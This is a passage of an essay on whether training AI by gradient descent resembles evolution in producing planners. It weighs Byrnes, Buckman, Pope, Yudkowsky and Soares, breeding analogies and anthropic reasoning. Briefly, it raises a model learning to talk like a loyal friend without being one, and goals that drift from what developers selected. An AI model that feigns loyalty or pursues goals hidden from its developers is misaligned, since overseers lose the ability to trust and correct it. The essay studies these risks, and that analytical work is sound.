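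Byrnes compares training to learning within a lifetime. The engineers take the place of evolution because they design the learning algorithm. Buckman instead compares training to evolution, because both are slow and need enormous amounts of experience. In his comparison, human learning corresponds to a trained model picking up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

| In biology | Byrnes's counterpart | Buckman's counterpart |
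|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Engineers writing and testing code | Gradient descent |
| The genome | The code | The trained weights |
| Learning during life | Gradient descent | Learning from the prompt |
| An adult's knowledge and habits | The trained network | The model after it has read the prompt |

Buckman admits that his version fits badly in one respect, because a model starts each session knowing far more than a newborn baby does.

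Byrnes's choice matters for the claim that selection can produce a planner. He thinks the neocortex runs a learning algorithm that builds a predictive model of the world and chooses actions with foresight. If evolution designed that algorithm and a lifetime of learning only fills it with knowledge, then humans plan because their learning runs inside a system already built to plan, and their example doesn't show that gradient descent will find planning in a network whose engineers didn't provide for it. Advanced AI might still plan because someone designed it to.

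In 2021 Byrnes gave several reasons to expect people to do this design work. Automated search is good at producing programs that run quickly but are very complicated, such as ones that recognize trucks, whereas learning algorithms take a long time to run and rest on a few simple principles. People had also invented all the well-known learning algorithms. This argument was a little too strong, since automated searches have rediscovered some learning rules from scratch.

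He also described a problem with training a network to learn for itself. Suppose the task is to read a biology textbook and answer questions about it. A network can succeed by learning from the book or by starting with biology already stored in its weights. The more biology its weights already store, the less it gains from learning. The funnel prevented this problem in evolution, because a genome is too small to hold a biology textbook.

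The same problem could arise for planning, since a network that trains on the same few mazes can memorize the routes. Designers can get some of the funnel's effect by varying the tasks, as the Sokoban researchers did with their levels.

Byrnes said the weakest point in this part of his argument was the case of a network that both stores knowledge and expands it unaided. He accepted that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, already did some of this, but only up to a point, and that the comparison with evolution might be fair if such a system succeeded.

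Some researchers disagree that evolution mainly produced a learner. In a reply to CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, Byrnes says that researchers such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give learning within a lifetime a smaller role than he does, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to them. If much of human planning is innate, natural selection produced more of it directly, and the comparison with gradient descent is stronger.

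### Pope's objection to the claims about speed and goals

Quintin Pope uses the same two levels to argue against a sudden jump in AI abilities. On his account, human abilities jumped because culture preserved learning that other animals lose when they die. Training keeps the weights from one step to the next, so there is no huge store of lost learning to recover. *A lens on the sharp left turn* compares training, as Pope describes it, to a single continuous lifetime.

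Pope says that to recreate the human jump, developers would have to build an inner learner on purpose, give it billions of times as much optimization as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He considers this a bad use of computing power even for someone who cares only about abilities. He does think progress could become very fast for other reasons, such as AI systems contributing to AI research.

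One reply is that training has since moved some way towards two levels. Developers now reward models for the results of long written reasoning, so a lot of computation happens inside the model between weight updates. But the model normally discards that reasoning at the end of a task, and only what the training step captures in the weights remains. The resemblance would be much closer if models could pass what they worked out to their successors.

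Pope also disputes the common claim that evolution trained humans in one environment and that their goals went wrong in another, as when they use contraception. He argues that a modern person's brain learned from modern surroundings rather than the savanna, so ancient and modern humans are the results of two separate training runs. Their different behaviour therefore doesn't show how one trained system would behave in a new setting.

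This is a good objection to careless use of the example, but innate drives did come from the ancestral environment, and they still affect what people learn to want. *A lens on the sharp left turn* describes Byrnes's suggestion for keeping part of the analogy. He imagines a designer called "Ev" who sets up the first humans with a taste for sweet food, without foreseeing ice cream, and then stays away for 100,000 years. The story suits an AI that keeps learning for a long time without correction, but it is much less suitable for one whose developers check and adjust it every week.

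Neither argument counts against the modest claim. Pope assumes that evolution made a powerful inner learner and disputes only what AI developers should infer from that.

### Training on text written by planners

The first animal that planned had no other planner to copy, whereas language models learn from an enormous amount of text written by people who plan, including recipes, travel advice, proofs and arguments about what to do next.

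Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a model doesn't necessarily become like the people it imitates. They compare its training to sitting in a box and predicting the conversations of aliens. A model can learn what drunk people tend to say without getting drunk, and it could learn to talk like a loyal friend without being one. This is a reasonable point about feelings and goals.

The argument that a model can predict what people write without being like them is less convincing for planners than for drunk people, because making a plan is one way to predict what a planner will write. Text also makes planning easier to learn. If a document compares three routes and rejects two, a model that learns to continue such documents has learned to write out a small search, so gradient descent doesn't have to assemble the method from parts that were useless by themselves.

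However, much writing leaves out the search for a plan. A recipe gives the version that worked, not the failed attempts. A model trained on recipes may learn what good plans look like without learning how to find one, so it could do badly with an unusual set of ingredients. Training on human text makes planning more likely, especially in written reasoning, but a fluent plan is weak evidence that the model compared it with alternatives.

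### Breeders and trainers

No one directs natural selection, whereas in gradient descent developers choose both the training data and the score. According to the selective-breeding proposal, this is the main flaw in the usual analogy. Dog breeders have similar control because they decide which behaviour to reward and where their animals live. Over thousands of years, dogs have developed smaller adrenal glands than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

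According to the proposal, breeding isn't a perfect match for gradient descent either. A breeder must wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight. Learning in the brain is more like gradient descent in that respect, but nobody can freely choose what a human brain finds rewarding, and cruelty or cheating is sometimes rewarding. Training combines the fine adjustments of learning with a breeder's control over what is rewarded.

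Most of this concerns goals, where the comparison is only moderately reassuring. A breeder selects for how a dog behaves in the situations it meets, and even the proposal expresses doubt that a superintelligent dog would want a future that people would like. Controlling the score also doesn't guarantee control over the result. Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers who tried to recreate the conditions of early human life wouldn't get human values, because even evolution would probably produce something different if it started again from jellyfish.

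Developers can select for planning, just as breeders can select for an ability that nature never favoured, and this affects whether a planner will appear. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could offer a smooth series of increasingly hard intelligence tests that rewards each small advance. Natural selection offered no such series, and much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems.

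Starting with easy tests may not be enough. Saphra found that a simple task early in training can be "poison" for a larger model, because the model settles on an easy solution, then memorizes the exceptions. A network trained first on mazes where turning left always works might never learn to search. Developers can make a planner much more likely than natural selection did, but they need to choose tasks that routines can't solve, and they often can't tell in advance which tasks those are.

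### Only planners ask how planners arise

Even if training worked exactly like evolution, humans would be problematic evidence. Only planners can ask how often selection produces planners, so anyone who asks must live on a planet where selection has produced them at least once.

Shulman and Bostrom explain the problem with two possibilities. In one, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, it requires so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, every civilization that evolves will find that evolution produced its ancestors. The existence of humans shows that the outcome is possible, which is enough to support the modest claim, but it may not be evidence of how likely the outcome is.

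Whether it gives us any information depends on an unsettled question in probability. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so seeing that you are in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for worlds with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number, so the two effects cancel out.

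The self-indication assumption, applied to planets, strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that the assumption could outweigh almost any evidence from biology, and some people find this hard to accept. If we use only self-sampling and compare ourselves with other evolved intelligent beings, the existence of humans doesn't indicate whether intelligence evolves easily or rarely. We then need evidence that observers wouldn't be bound to find.

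Repeated evolution is evidence of that kind, because humans could exist only if their ancestors could plan, but could exist whether or not crows and octopuses did. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. If complex brains and flexible behaviour were extremely hard to evolve from such an animal, we would expect to find them only in our own line.

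This answers only part of the problem. The evidence for planning is weaker in birds than in mammals, and clever behaviour in an octopus might come from routines rather than planning. All these animals also inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and they may have inherited some less obvious advantage too. Eyes, for instance, evolved separately in many lineages, but they all rely on light-sensitive proteins that a common ancestor already had. In a set of slides, Shulman raises the possibility that the nervous system these animals inherited was unusually easy to extend, and that we see it on Earth only because observers couldn't have evolved without it.

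There may also be a difficult step between a crow's abilities and a human's. Human-level intelligence evolved only once, but that isn't strong evidence of such a step, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Humans have occupied the niche and driven many species to extinction.

The timing of evolutionary steps is another clue to how hard they were, but a step that happened fairly quickly wasn't necessarily easy. Suppose people have one hour to pick five locks, and we hear only from those who succeed. A lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years will both appear to have taken perhaps fifteen or twenty minutes, because we never hear from anyone who took longer.

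The time left over is more informative. If intelligence needed many very unlikely steps, the planets that produced it would tend to do so just before their time ran out. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and humans appeared with 1.1 billion left, they appeared four fifths of the way through. With seven very unlikely steps, a planet that produces intelligence has a 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, chance of doing so that early. With twenty steps, the chance is about 1 percent. Evolution therefore probably didn't need dozens of very unlikely steps, though it may have needed a few.

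These clues suggest that evolving some planning wasn't extraordinarily hard once animals had nervous systems. They provide much less evidence about how hard it was to evolve nervous systems. Engineers start with artificial neurons, so they may have skipped the difficult part, unless real neurons do something important that artificial ones leave out.

Trained networks avoid the observer problem because the researcher's existence doesn't depend on whether the networks plan. A researcher can train a hundred networks and count how many do, even if the answer is none. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar planning machinery in all five of the Sokoban networks they examined, which is better evidence of how often training produces planners in that game than any number of human planners. But people study Sokoban because it rewards planning. To estimate how often training produces planners in general,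 researchers would need to choose a wide range of tasks before knowing which ones produce planners.
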